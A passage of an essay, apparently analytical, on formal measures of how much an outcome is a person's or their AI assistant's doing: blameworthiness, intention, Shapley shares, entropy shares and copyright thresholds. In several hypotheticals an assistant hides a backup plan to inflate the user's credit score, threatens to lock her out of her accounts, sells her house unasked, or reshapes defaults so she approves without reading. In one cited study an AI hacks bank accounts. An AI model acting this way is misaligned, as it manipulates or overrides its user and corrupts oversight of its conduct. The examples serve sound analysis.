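If the result is negative, δ is set to 0. For Dana, the sale is certain if she orders it and has probability 0.3 if she says "keep", so δ = 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

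They then discount for cost. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, δ for Tom's death is 1, but we don't usually blame Bob. The degree of blameworthiness is:

δ × (N − the extra cost of the alternative) / N

The extra cost is 0 if the alternative is no more costly than the act. N is a number larger than the cost of any available act, and a larger N makes costs matter less. When there are several alternatives, the score is the highest that any of them gives.

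Suppose saying "keep" would start a quarrel with Dana's brother, at a cost of 2. With N = 10, her blameworthiness for the sale is 0.7 × 8/10 = 0.56. With N = 4, it is 0.7 × 2/4 = 0.35. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the size of the discount is "somewhat subjective".

If Dana is certain of the backup, the probability of a sale is 1 whatever she says. Then δ = 0, so her score is 0, although she gave the order, the assistant carried it out, and the order was an actual cause of the sale under the Halpern–Pearl definition. If she assigns probability q to the backup, her score before the discount is 1 − q.

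Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner defend the score of zero with the example of an election in which Jones votes for Smith, and the army will install Smith if he loses. They think it reasonable that Jones has no blameworthiness for the result if the army is certain to succeed, though they doubt anyone could be that certain. A zero is plausible for blame, since nothing Jones did made matters worse, but it is less plausible for authorship, because Dana's credit for a decision she made and carried out would depend on a plan the assistant never used.

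The score is also easy to game if it uses Dana's beliefs, because an assistant with a backup plan can raise her score from 0 to 1 by hiding the plan from her. Using the assistant's beliefs instead prevents this, but her score is then 0 whether or not she knows about the plan.

Blameworthiness does handle the switch case correctly. The house sells no matter which buyer Dana picks, so δ = 0, and we don't need to decide which imagined situations are normal.

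### Intention

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat intention separately. Roughly, a person intends an outcome if they would have had no reason to act if it were going to happen anyway. Suppose selling the house is worth 5 to Dana, keeping it is worth 0, and the effort of giving the order subtracts 1. She orders the sale because ordering gets her 4 and saying "keep" gets her 0. If the house were going to be sold whatever she did, ordering would still get her 4, but saying "keep" would get her 5. She would then have no reason to order, so by this definition she intended the sale.

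The full definition uses the smallest set of outcomes that, if already fixed, would remove the person's reason to act. This covers people with two aims, such as a bomber who wants two people dead and would still plant the bomb if only one of them were going to die anyway. The intended result must also be the best one the person thought possible. If a patient dies during surgery, the surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived but didn't intend the death.

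Intention fits authorship better than blameworthiness does, because it concerns why Dana acted. If she doesn't know about the backup, she intends the sale she orders, even though her blameworthiness is 0 when calculated with the true probabilities. If she knows about the backup and cares only about whether the house sells, ordering the sale gains her nothing, and she no longer counts as intending to affect it. In the rubber-stamp case, she never opened the notice and didn't think a sale was possible, so she didn't intend one.

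The switch case resembles an example in which someone chooses between two jobs that pay the same, one of which would impress their girlfriend. If they take that job, they intend both to earn the money and to impress her when the alternative is no job, but only to impress her when the alternative is the other job. Dana's only alternative is selling to the other buyer, so she intends to sell to this buyer but doesn't intend that the house be sold.

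The definition also covers accidents. Louis plans to kill his uncle, but on the way he gets so agitated that he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted the death and caused it, but he didn't intend it. If Dana wanted to sell, but did so by accident when she hit the wrong button while reading her mail, we should probably say she didn't intend the sale either.

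But intention alone doesn't determine authorship. A person can intend an outcome that somebody else brings about, so we still need a test for causation. A person can also author something they foresaw but didn't intend. If Dana sells knowing that her lodger will have to move out, his departure is partly her doing. The definition also takes her preferences as they are, so by this definition she fully intends the sale in the persuasion case, even though the assistant talked her into it.

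Whether someone intended an outcome also depends on which variables the model includes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who studies because she wants good grades and the job they lead to, either of which alone would be worth the effort. In the simplest model, she intends the grades but not the job. Once they add a variable for her sense of accomplishment, she intends both.

### Beckers's three conditions

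Beckers defines an agent as responsible for an outcome if they had control over their act, the act caused the outcome under the CNESS definition of causation, and they believed they could have avoided being responsible by acting differently. The belief condition is circular as written because it mentions responsibility, so it has to be made more specific.

Beckers gives a counterexample to each of two earlier ways of assigning responsibility. One, based on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, holds people responsible if they failed to minimise the probability of the outcome. But if every member of a firing squad is certain that the others will shoot, no shot raises the probability of the death, so nobody is responsible, which Beckers calls unacceptable.

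The other, from the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, is to hold people responsible if they failed to minimise the probability of *causing* the outcome. Beckers describes a bomb that explodes if either of two assassins turns on a switch. The second assassin thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the first will do so, and turns on their own, raising the probability of an explosion from 0.6 to 1. Because of the way the detonators are wired, turning the switch on has only a 0.4 chance of being a cause of the explosion, while leaving it off would have had a 0.6 chance. Under this definition, the second assassin would not be responsible for the explosion, despite having made it certain.

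In Beckers's own version, an agent meets the condition if some alternative would have made the outcome less likely, or would have left it just as likely but made the agent less likely to be its cause.

This gives Dana credit in the backup case even if she is certain of the backup. The sale has probability 1 whatever she says, but saying "sell" would cause it and, under CNESS, saying "keep" would not. In the switch case, choosing either buyer would cause the sale, so she couldn't have avoided causing it and isn't responsible. The condition about belief distinguishes these two cases, which CNESS alone can't do.

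If we add a variable for the listing, she loses the credit because the equations then match those of the switch case. She keeps it only if the backup responds to the missing listing instead of to her words.

Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility as the rise in the outcome's probability plus a weight α times the rise in the probability of causing it. Dana scores 1 + α in the order case, 0.7 + α if she thinks the backup has probability 0.3, and α if she is certain of it. Beckers doesn't fix α, so a designer would have to decide how much credit a person deserves for causing an outcome that would have happened anyway.

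In the table below, blameworthiness leaves out costs and uses the true probabilities. The last two columns use Dana's own beliefs, and she does not know about the backup or about the sale she could veto.

| Case | Degree of responsibility | Blameworthiness | Did she intend the sale? | Responsible under Beckers's definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Backup | 1, 1/2 or 0, depending on the model | 0 | Yes | Yes |
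| Switch | 1 with a variable for each contract | 0 | No, only the buyer | No |
| Mind reader | 0 for her words, 1 for her wish | 0 for her words | No | No |
| Menu | 1 | 1 | Yes, compared with refusing both | Yes |
| Persuasion | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Rubber stamp | 1 | 1 | No | No |

Every measure gives Dana full credit in the persuasion case. The control condition might have changed this result, but Beckers assumes it is always met, reasoning that an AI system controls any act that results from the correct operation of its program. Dana, however, may not have been in control of her decision if the assistant had been persuading her.

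Beckers suggests that AI systems could use such a definition to avoid becoming responsible for harm. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also models agents that weigh their expected reward against the responsibility they may incur. An assistant built this way might have a reason to get Dana's signature on anything risky.

### Responsibility without causal effect

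*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) applies blameworthiness to systems in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. The blameworthiness of using the AI is the rise in the probability of a wrong decision compared with a person deciding every case alone, with a discount for the effort saved.

They then sort individual errors. An error is avoidable if the person working alone would not have made it, and inevitable if they would have. An error is flagged if the AI asked for help. The person is responsible for inevitable errors that the AI flagged. The AI and whoever designed the flagging are responsible for all the others.

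Qi and colleagues hold the AI responsible even for unflagged inevitable errors, where asking would have changed nothing because the person would have made the same mistake. They acknowledge that this may seem counterintuitive, but justify it by a standard of conduct under which an AI should always consider whether asking a human might help.

They tried the method on two tasks. In the first, GPT-4 replaced one of two human markers of school essays. Agreement with the correct grades was 0.478, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and they report a blameworthiness of 1 − 0.478 = 0.522. This is a loose use of their definition, because the agreement score isn't a probability and can fall to −1, which would make the blameworthiness 2. The correct grades also came from human markers, so any disagreement counts against the system even if GPT-4's grade was better.

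The other task was detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, using a dataset of 5,863 images. The combined system's F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.831, compared with 0.896 for the baseline. The system made 73 avoidable errors and 85 inevitable ones, of which the AI flagged only 2. Under the study's rule, the AI and the designers of the flagging are responsible for 156 of the 158 errors, although asking for help would have prevented only 73. A stronger neural network played the role of the human, so the study shows how to assign responsibility for errors but provides no evidence about human doctors.

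A standard of conduct could help decide who authored an outcome. In the mind reader case, the assistant sold without asking Dana, who would have told it to sell. Asking would have made no difference, so it is hard to identify what the assistant did wrong using measures based on outcomes. If the standard requires the assistant to ask first, the sale counts as the assistant's doing. But an assistant can meet that standard by asking about everything, and Dana would soon stop reading the questions.

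### How people judge humans and AIs

These definitions don't have to match ordinary judgment, but a large mismatch would be a reason to doubt them. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments with British and American participants. In the basic story, a user tells an AI to make money, and the AI does so by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated the user and the AI from 0 to 100 on causality, blame and how well each could have foreseen the outcome. They also rated how likely the outcome would have been without the user and without the AI.

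One experiment varied who chose the goal and the means, with just over 50 people reading each version.

| Who chose what | Causality: user | Causality: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the hacking | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose both | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

When the user chose everything, participants thought the outcome depended about equally on the user and the AI, but they blamed the user far more, so counterfactual dependence alone can't explain their judgments. The important factor seems to have been who chose the hacking. Whether the AI also chose the goal made no significant difference, which is surprising because a user who asked for nothing of the kind still received a causality score of 48.

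Participants also gave humans higher causality ratings than AIs for doing the same thing. A human who gave the full instruction to hack scored 82, while an AI that gave it to a human scored 56. A human who carried out that instruction scored 84, while an AI that did so scored 62.

The description of the AI mattered too. In the scenario where the AI chose to hack, the user's causality rating fell from 51 to 25 when Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model and a tool that acts. The user did the same thing in both versions. So people's judgments, like the results of the formal definitions, can change with the level of detail in the description.

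Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg (2024) used a task with several steps in *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*. Fifty people watched 16 simulated commutes in which a human and an AI shared the driving and arrived late. The AI knew about traffic, and the human knew about road closures. At one point in each trip, the human decided who would drive the rest of the way.

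The 16 trips formed eight pairs. The two trips in each pair looked the same, but the opposite decision would have got the car there on time in only one of them. Participants held the human an average of 6.48 points more responsible in that trip, on a 100-point scale. The 95% interval ran from −0.75 to 13.78, so the effect may be small or absent.

A counterfactual model, based on what would have happened otherwise and how expected the other decision was, predicted the human's average ratings much better (a correlation of 0.83) than the time the human spent driving did (0.38). For the AI, driving time was the better predictor (0.96, against 0.64 for the counterfactual model), although the AI's ratings varied little between trips. People may judge a human by the choice they made and an AI by how much it did. But individual participants differed a lot. Driving time was the best predictor of the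 human's rating for 21 of the 50 participants, and the full counterfactual model was best for only 3.

How people divide blame also depends on who is eligible for it. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 mock jurors to divide the fault for accidents involving generative AI, and 36% gave some of it to the AI. The researchers then told the jurors that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide it again. The jurors often moved the AI's share to the victim or the user instead of the company that deployed the system, in between 27% and 73% of the relevant answers, depending on how the researchers counted. A scheme that credits only people could similarly give Dana credit for the assistant's decisions because nobody else can receive it.

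### Good and neutral outcomes

Almost everything above was designed for harmful outcomes, but most of what an assistant does for Dana is harmless or useful. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that their formula doesn't apply directly to good outcomes. Suppose Bob does nothing and Tom lives. Bob could have shot Tom, so the formula gives Bob a score of 1 for Tom's survival, but it would be strange to praise Bob for not shooting him.

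Their definition of praiseworthiness therefore differs in three ways. It compares the act only with a default action, which is usually doing nothing. Extra effort raises the score, where a costly alternative lowered it for blame. And the person must have intended the outcome. (The formula they print for effort can go above 1, which is what they were trying to prevent, but the idea is clear enough.)

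As a result, the same sale can have two scores. Suppose Dana orders the sale, the backup probability is 0.3, saying "keep" would lead to a quarrel with a cost of 2, and N = 10. If the sale is bad, her blameworthiness is 0.56. Ordering it took no extra effort, so her praiseworthiness is 0.7 if the sale is good, she intended it, and the default is to keep the house. Whoever calculates her score must first decide whether she was right to sell, and the assistant shouldn't be the one to do that.

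Costs can matter to authorship, although it would be simpler to use δ and ignore them. If the assistant threatened to lock Dana out of her accounts unless she sold her house, the sale would be less her own doing. If a buyer offered twice what the house was worth, refusing would also be expensive, but selling would still be her choice. A discount based only on the size of the cost would treat the threat and the good offer the same way.

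The beliefs a person *should* have had are also a poor basis for measuring authorship. They make sense for blame, because carelessness is a fault. In the rubber-stamp case, Dana should perhaps have opened the notice, and if the sale ruins her, we might partly blame her for that. But if the sale makes her rich, her failure to open the notice doesn't make it her achievement.

There is some evidence that people treat credit and blame alike. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, ran two experiments with 200 people each, in which an AI or a human advised on bail decisions or made them. Participants' answers about praise followed the same pattern as those about blame, liability and causation, and they rated AIs and humans similarly on all of these. Oddly, participants in Stuart and Kneer's *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) blamed an AI less when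 it caused harm than when it took the same risk and caused none.

These experiments didn't test whether using an AI lowers the credit a person gets. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) describes an influential argument by Porsdam Mann and colleagues that it should lower credit, because people who write with an AI's help can still be blamed for mistakes but don't deserve matching praise for what goes well. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) describes the result as "losing on both sides". If that is right, a single number can't measure both credit and blame, even when the person and the AI each did the same work.

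The default action may be the most useful part of praiseworthiness for measuring authorship. If the default is to do nothing, Dana gets full credit for a sale she ordered and none for one she merely failed to veto. But the assistant may be able to choose what happens when she does nothing. If it replaced "the house will sell unless you object" with "tap here to confirm", and Dana tapped without reading, her score would go from 0 to 1.

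## Dividing an outcome into a human share and an AI share

Most of the scores so far can reach their maximum for several parties at once. But shares have to add up to 1, so any credit given to the assistant reduces Dana's. People often want shares, for example when a court splits damages between a driver and a carmaker, or a teacher asks how much of an essay the student wrote.

### The Shapley value

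The best-known rule for dividing a joint result comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for splitting the gains when people achieve more together than they would separately. Imagine the parties joining one at a time, and credit each with the amount by which the total rises when they join. The rise can depend on who is already there, so repeat this for every possible order of joining and take each party's average. For party j among n parties, this gives:

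credit of j = the sum, over every group G that includes j, of (|G| − 1)! × (n − |G|)! / n! × [v(G) − v(G without j)]

Here v(G) is what group G achieves without the others, and |G| is its number of members. The fraction is the proportion of joining orders in which the other members of G come first, then j, then everyone outside G. With two parties, the formula averages what j adds alone and what j adds to the other party.

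Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, use this rule to divide blame. Suppose 100 fishermen share a lake, and all the fish will die if at least 10 of them overfish. Each is nearly certain that 10 others will, so each overfishes too. Each fisherman's blameworthiness is then close to 0, as in Beckers's firing squad, although together they are clearly to blame. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore score the group first, based on how much less likely it could have made the outcome by coordinating, and reduce the score if coordinating would have been difficult. If the fishermen could easily have agreed on a limit, the group might score close to 1, and the Shapley value would give each fisherman about 0.01 if they were identical. If no two of them spoke the same language, the group's score would be low.

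The argument for using the Shapley value is that it's the only rule with three attractive properties. The individual scores add up to the group's score, renaming people doesn't change their scores, and a person's score never falls if the amount they add to every group stays the same or rises.

In their numerical example, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill, and five members vote no. The group's total blame is 0.390. One of the five believes that changing her vote would have cost her 2,000, and her share of the blame is 0.073. If she had put the cost at 500, her share would be 0.120 and the total would be the same. A member who held the first set of beliefs but voted yes would still get 0.022, because she could have put pressure on the others. That may be fair for blame, but a measure of authorship built this way could credit Dana with part of a sale she opposed, because she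 could have opposed it harder.

We can also apply the Shapley value directly to the sale. Let v be 1 if the house sells and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose that an absent assistant does nothing and an absent Dana gives no instructions. In the order case, neither party sells the house alone, so each gets 1/2. But if Dana would have sold through an estate agent without the assistant, she gets 1 and the assistant gets 0. Most people would call the sale hers in both cases.

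She also gets 1/2 in the menu and persuasion cases, and 0 in the other four, where the assistant sells the house without any instructions from her. In the rubber-stamp case, her share rises from 0 to 1/2 if we compare her silence with a veto instead of with doing nothing.

### Inputs that multiply

The baseline matters even more when each party makes the other's work more valuable. Suppose a sales campaign's value is the quality of Dana's description of the house multiplied by the number of buyers the assistant reaches. If her description scores 2 and the assistant reaches 50 buyers, the campaign is worth 100.

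Suppose first that an absent party counts as 1, as if a standard description replaced Dana's and a single neighbour saw the listing. Dana alone would produce 2, the assistant alone 50, and the two together 100. With neither of them the result would be 1, so there are 99 to divide. Dana adds 1 if she joins first (from 1 to 2) and 50 if she joins second (from 50 to 100). Her Shapley credit is the average of these two amounts, 25.5, or about 26% of the 99.

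If an absent party instead counts as 0, because there is then no description or no audience, neither party can produce anything alone. They split the 100 equally, so Dana's share is 50%, even though she and the assistant did the same work in both calculations.

The 99 is hard to divide because part of it is joint. Dana alone adds 1, the assistant alone adds 49, and the remaining 49 appears only when they work together. The Shapley value gives each of them half of this joint part, but the arithmetic doesn't require an equal split. Dana's share would be 1% if the whole joint part went to the assistant and 51% if it went to her. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, which leaves no joint part to divide. Dana's share would then be log 2 / log 100, or 15%, but that is a share of the logarithm of the value rather than of the value itself.

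The biologist Richard Lewontin made the general argument in 1974, in a discussion of genes and environment. If two people each lay bricks for a wall, we can measure their contributions by counting bricks. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't determine how much of the wall each built by comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks. In 1988 the philosopher Elliott Sober took up the same problem for causal responsibility in general. When the effect of one cause depends on the level of another, there is no unique answer to how much each contributed.

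Friedenberg and Halpern report that the philosopher David Cooper made a similar argument about groups of people. He compared collective responsibility to a stew, whose flavour comes from the way the ingredients combine and can't be divided into an amount from each one. They think Cooper would reject the requirement that individual scores add up to the group's score.

One reply is to choose a baseline by convention and apply it consistently, which is reasonable when somebody has to pay. Friedenberg and Halpern cite Ferey and Dehez, who use the Shapley value to divide damages between people who caused harm one after another, and who find that the results fit some earlier court decisions. A convention can be fair even if it doesn't reveal a hidden fact about who did what. But if an AI's objective includes Dana's share, the designers have to choose what her absence means in every kind of decision,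 and that choice can move her share from 26% to 50%.

Another reply is that causes contribute by degrees. The philosopher Alex Kaiserman, for example, argues that wrongdoers should be liable only to the degree that their wrongdoing contributed to the loss. We would still have to choose a scale. We might measure how much less likely the outcome would have been without each party, then scale the results to add up to 1. If the assistant's backup plan again has a probability of 0.3, removing Dana's order lowers the probability of a sale by 0.7 and removing the assistant lowers it by 1, so Dana's share is 0.7/1.7, or 41%. With the same probabilities, the Shapley value gives her 35%. Both rules seem sensible, and I can't see what fact about the sale would make one of them correct.

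### Human share as leftover uncertainty

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, don't try to divide a single outcome. They consider many decisions made with the same system, and ask how much uncertainty about the final action remains once we know everything the automation detected, inferred and recommended. They credit the remainder to the person:

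human share = H(Z | the automation's variables) / H(Z)

In the simplest case, the system makes a recommendation Y and the person then chooses X. The human share is H(X | Y) / H(X), which equals [H(X, Y) − H(Y)] / H(X). H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The share is 0 if the recommendation always determines the choice, and 1 if the two are independent.

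Douer and Meyer's main example is a weapon system that classifies objects as targets but leaves the final say to a person. If the system is more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects, a rational person should mostly follow it, and the human share falls below 20%. The share is the same whether the person has to approve each attack or only has the power to stop it. They conclude that requiring a human in the loop doesn't guarantee the human a meaningful role.

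*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two experiments that tested the model. In the first, 60 students judged from the length of a rectangle whether a factory item was defective, while a red or green light showed them a system's opinion. The researchers varied how well the students and the system could tell defective items from good ones. The second experiment paired 30 students of low accuracy with two accurate systems, one of which raised many false alarms to avoid missing defects. The formula printed in the paper subtracts H(X) where it should subtract H(Y).

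The theoretical share in the table is what the model predicts for a perfectly rational person. The measured share comes from the students' actual choices, and the felt share is how the students rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Student's accuracy | System's accuracy | Theoretical share | Measured share | Felt share (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
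| Low | High | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| High | High | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Low | High (second experiment) | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Low | High, with many false alarms | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Across these six averages, the correlation was 0.98 between theoretical and measured shares and 0.94 between measured and felt shares. These correlations rest on only six points, two of which come from the same condition. The model was also far off for students with low accuracy who used an accurate system, as their measured share was almost four times the prediction. These students overestimated their own ability, and their extra share largely made the results worse, because they would have done better to ignore the rectangle and copy the light.

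Outside observers may judge differently. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes a dairy where an alert tells the operator that a milk tank is empty and ready for cleaning. The alert is right 99.975% of the time, so the operator should always obey it, even when it seems wrong, and the operator's share is therefore 0. The researchers asked five employees about a case in which a false alert led the operator to pump detergent into a full tank, ruining about 2,000 litres of milk. The operator rated their own responsibility as low. The shift supervisor, the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker rated it much higher, and the supervisor held the operator fully responsible.

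### Noise counts as contribution

Suppose an assistant advises Dana on many small sales, recommending "sell" half the time and "keep" half the time. She follows the advice except that, at random, she does the opposite 10% of the time. Her choices are also split evenly, so H(X) = 1 bit. Once we know the advice, the remaining uncertainty is:

H(X | Y) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits

Her share is 0.47, although she contributes only mistakes. If she tossed a coin every time, her share would be 1. If she always deliberately did the opposite of the advice, it would be 0, because the advice would predict her choices perfectly. It would also be 0 if she studied every offer herself and always reached the same conclusion as the assistant.

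Her share also depends on the mix of cases. If the assistant recommends "sell" 90% of the time and she still overrides it at random 10% of the time, H(X) falls to 0.68 bits and her share rises to 0.69. Lewontin similarly warned that the share of variation that genes explain in a population depends on which genes and environments the population contains.

The formula also gives strange results in several test cases. When the house is certain to sell, as in the switch case, H(Z) = 0 and the share is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. In the order case, the assistant receives Dana's instruction before acting on it. If that instruction counts as one of the automation's variables, it fully predicts the sale and Dana's share is 0. If we instead treat the assistant as a messenger with no variables of its own, her share is 1. Douer and Meyer mainly apply the formula to a system that advises a person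 who then decides, and it works less well when the person speaks first.

The model also attributes all the leftover uncertainty to the person, so if an assistant makes random choices that nobody records, Dana gets the credit for them. Leaving any of the automation's variables out of the calculation can raise her share but never lower it, so a company could make its users look more involved by keeping poorer records.

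### Measuring the human part of a text

The simplest way to measure a person's share of a text is to count words. *NIRVANA* (2026), a dataset of student essays written with ChatGPT's help, calculates the fraction of words in the final essay that the student wrote. Most essays are almost entirely the student's words or almost entirely ChatGPT's. On this measure, a student who pastes in 500 words from ChatGPT and carefully cuts them to the best 100 scores 0. A second measure counts additions and deletions, so the student gets credit for deleting ChatGPT's text. *NIRVANA* acknowledges that neither measure captures the work of planning an essay or deciding that a paragraph should stay as it is.

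Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, use information instead of words. They ask how surprising a text is to a language model, measured by the negative logarithm of its probability, and how much less surprising it becomes once the model sees the person's prompt:

human share = (surprise without the prompt − surprise with the prompt) / surprise without the prompt

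If Dana's letter to a buyer has a surprise of 200 without her notes and 50 with them, her share is 150/200, or 0.75.

The researchers tested this on news articles, poems, and abstracts of papers and patents. The score was highest when the person supplied a full draft for polishing, and fell as the prompt shrank to a summary, a title or a subject. It matched human judgments on 96% of 1,500 pairs of texts. But the pairs included only texts whose scores differed by more than 0.1, and the researchers told the judges to define human contribution as the proportion of information that came from the person. The judges were therefore applying the researchers' definition, so their agreement isn't much evidence that the definition is right.

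With the same prompt, the person's share falls if the model writes a longer text or uses a higher temperature, a setting that makes its word choices more random. So this score also counts noise as contribution, but credits it to the AI. Xie and colleagues warn against treating their score as a measure of creativity or authorship, and note that selecting and editing an AI's output can be a significant creative contribution.

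The score is also easy to manipulate. In *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, Amin, Lu and Yin (2026) took a request that gave only an article's title, added eight random codes such as "PX-7A9-A11", and told the model to include them. Such a code is almost certain to appear when the prompt asks for it but almost impossible to predict otherwise, so it counts nearly in full toward the human share. Across 30 news items, adding the codes raised that share by 20 percentage points, compared with 17 for supplying a summary instead of a title.

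Amin and colleagues prove that a text's score is the average of its parts' scores, weighted by how surprising each part is. Suppose an article has a surprise of 400 and a human share of 0.40, and someone adds meaningless codes with a surprise of 100 and a human share of 0.95. The human share of the whole text rises to 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.51.

The measured human share also depends on which prompt the evaluator sees. For one model, the same articles had an average human share of 85% when the evaluator saw the full prompt and 15% when it saw the request without the codes.

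A prompt doesn't show who wrote it, and a better formula wouldn't fix that. Suppose Dana's notes should earn her a share of 0.8 if she wrote them and 0 if another AI did. If the record looks the same in both cases, any method that uses only the record must give her the same share in both. Even 0.4, which minimizes the worst-case error, is wrong by 0.4 in each case. Amin and colleagues conclude that certifying a human contribution requires evidence of how the text came about.

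These measures single out AI help in a way that people's judgments don't. *What Makes Creation Human?* reports research by Formosa and colleagues in which the more help a creator had, the less credit people gave them for authorship. The decline did not depend entirely on whether the help came from a human or an AI.

### What copyright law requires

Copyright law decides who counts as an author, but it doesn't calculate shares. In the clearest recent case in the United States, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture with his "Creativity Machine" as the sole author, according to Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied, but One Thing Is Cert-ain*. The Copyright Office refused, and in 2025 a federal appeals court agreed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that copyright requires a human author. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal, without giving reasons,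 according to Bomboy (2026), *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. The appeals court's decision stands, but it doesn't settle how much a person must contribute when they claim part of the authorship.

The US Copyright Office concluded in its January 2025 report on copyrightability that prompts alone, with the tools then generally available, don't give people enough control over the output to make them its authors, even if they revise a prompt repeatedly. People can still claim copyright in their own writing or drawing where it remains perceptible in the output, and in their creative arrangement or modification of AI material. The Office judges each case individually. *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (2025) describes a more generous decision by a Chinese court, which protected an AI-generated image after the claimant had used more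 than 30 prompts and edited the result in Photoshop.

In *Causing Copyright*, the law professor Balganesh argues that disputes over authorship are really about causation. In one of the article's examples, a photographer set up a camera among macaques, hoping they would approach it, and one of them pressed the button and took a picture. The Copyright Office's rules deny protection to a photograph taken by a monkey. Balganesh thinks the Office in effect decided that the photographer's part in causing the picture was insufficient, and that courts usually make such decisions too but present them as decisions about whether the work is original.

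Balganesh proposes a two-step test. The first step, "creation in fact", is to determine whether the person's actions contributed to the work, using the but-for test or the NESS test. The second, "legal creation", is to decide whether the contribution was significant enough to deserve protection, given the purpose of copyright. So even a theory that treats authorship as causation requires a further judgment about which causes matter. Balganesh expects the standard to vary between kinds of creative work.

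### Why the law uses a threshold

Courts often divide fault for an accident by percentage, because they can divide the damages in the same proportions. But copyright gives its owner a right to stop other people from copying, and it is hard to see what 26% of that right would be. Even joint authors in the United States own the copyright equally unless they agree otherwise, however much each of them wrote.

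Copyright can instead divide the work itself. If Dana writes three chapters of a book and an AI writes the rest, she can claim her chapters without anyone calculating her share of the whole. As with counting bricks, this works because the contributions are separate. When her ideas and the AI's sentences are mixed together on every page, her copyright depends on whether she contributed enough.

That question is also easier to answer than a request for a percentage, because a court needs evidence that some creative choice was hers but doesn't need to measure everything the AI did. *Man, Machine, and Masterpiece* (2026) explains that protection in the European Union depends on whether human creative judgment is identifiable in the work, and not on effort or contribution alone. A drawing made in an afternoon could therefore pass this test even if a month of work on prompts would not.

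Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, object that a threshold still requires us to separate the human's contribution from the AI's, which they think is often impossible when systems adapt to their users and choose their own methods. When nobody can trace the contributions, they would treat the two as equivalent and give the copyright to the person who directed the work. That rule may be practical for ownership, but it wouldn't tell us who authored the outcome. For example, if Dana told her assistant to manage her property and it sold her house without asking, a similar rule would credit her with the sale.

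A threshold might work better than a share in an AI's objective, because once Dana's share passed it, the assistant would gain nothing by withholding help to raise the share further. But somebody still has to decide where to set the threshold, and the menu case would probably fall close to it. *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* argues that a person who mainly selects from options an AI has generated may not have done enough to be an author. In the menu case, Dana chose between two offers after the assistant had rejected the other 98.

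## Whether a different choice would have led to a different outcome

Every way of dividing credit depended on what we assumed an absent Dana or an absent assistant would have done. Choice dependence needs neither assumption, because it keeps both parties in place and asks how much the outcome would have changed if the person had chosen differently. For the sale:

choice dependence = probability of a sale if Dana says "sell" − probability of a sale if she says "keep"

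This measure is the δ from the definition of blameworthiness, before any discount for costs, so Dana again scores 1 in the order case and 0 in the backup case. Raz cared about both what might have been and how the outcome came about, and this measure covers only the first.

### What Dana does and what she wants

Choosing differently can mean doing something different or wanting something different. Usually this makes no difference, because people ask for what they want. We can write that as D = W, where W is Dana's wish to sell and D is her order. There are then two ways to run the test:

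- **Action dependence.** Change D, leave W as it was, and see whether S changes.
- **Value dependence.** Change W, let D follow, and see whether S changes.

In the order case, where S = D, action dependence and value dependence are both 1. In the mind reader case, where S = W, action dependence is 0 and value dependence is 1. The reverse is also possible. Suppose Dana signs whatever her assistant sends her, including a sales contract in a language she can't read. The sale can't happen without her signature, so action dependence is 1. But she would have signed whether or not she wanted to sell, so value dependence is 0.

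Neither score is enough to establish authorship. A sale is Dana's own doing when her wish leads to her order and her order leads to the sale, and each score can fail to detect when one of these steps is missing.

Value dependence alone still has some merit. An assistant that keeps the right coffee in Dana's cupboard without being asked is doing what she wants, and most people would find it tiresome to confirm every bag. An assistant rewarded only for action dependence would have a reason to ask her about the coffee anyway.

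### Sen and Pettit on control

Amartya Sen defended something close to value dependence. Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, explains the dispute over what counts as control, which began with Sen's work on how a society should combine its members' preferences while leaving some personal matters to each of them. On the narrow reading, called direct control, a person controls a personal matter only if their own choice settles it. On the broader reading, called indirect control or effective freedom, the outcome only has to follow what they would have chosen, even if somebody else makes the choice.

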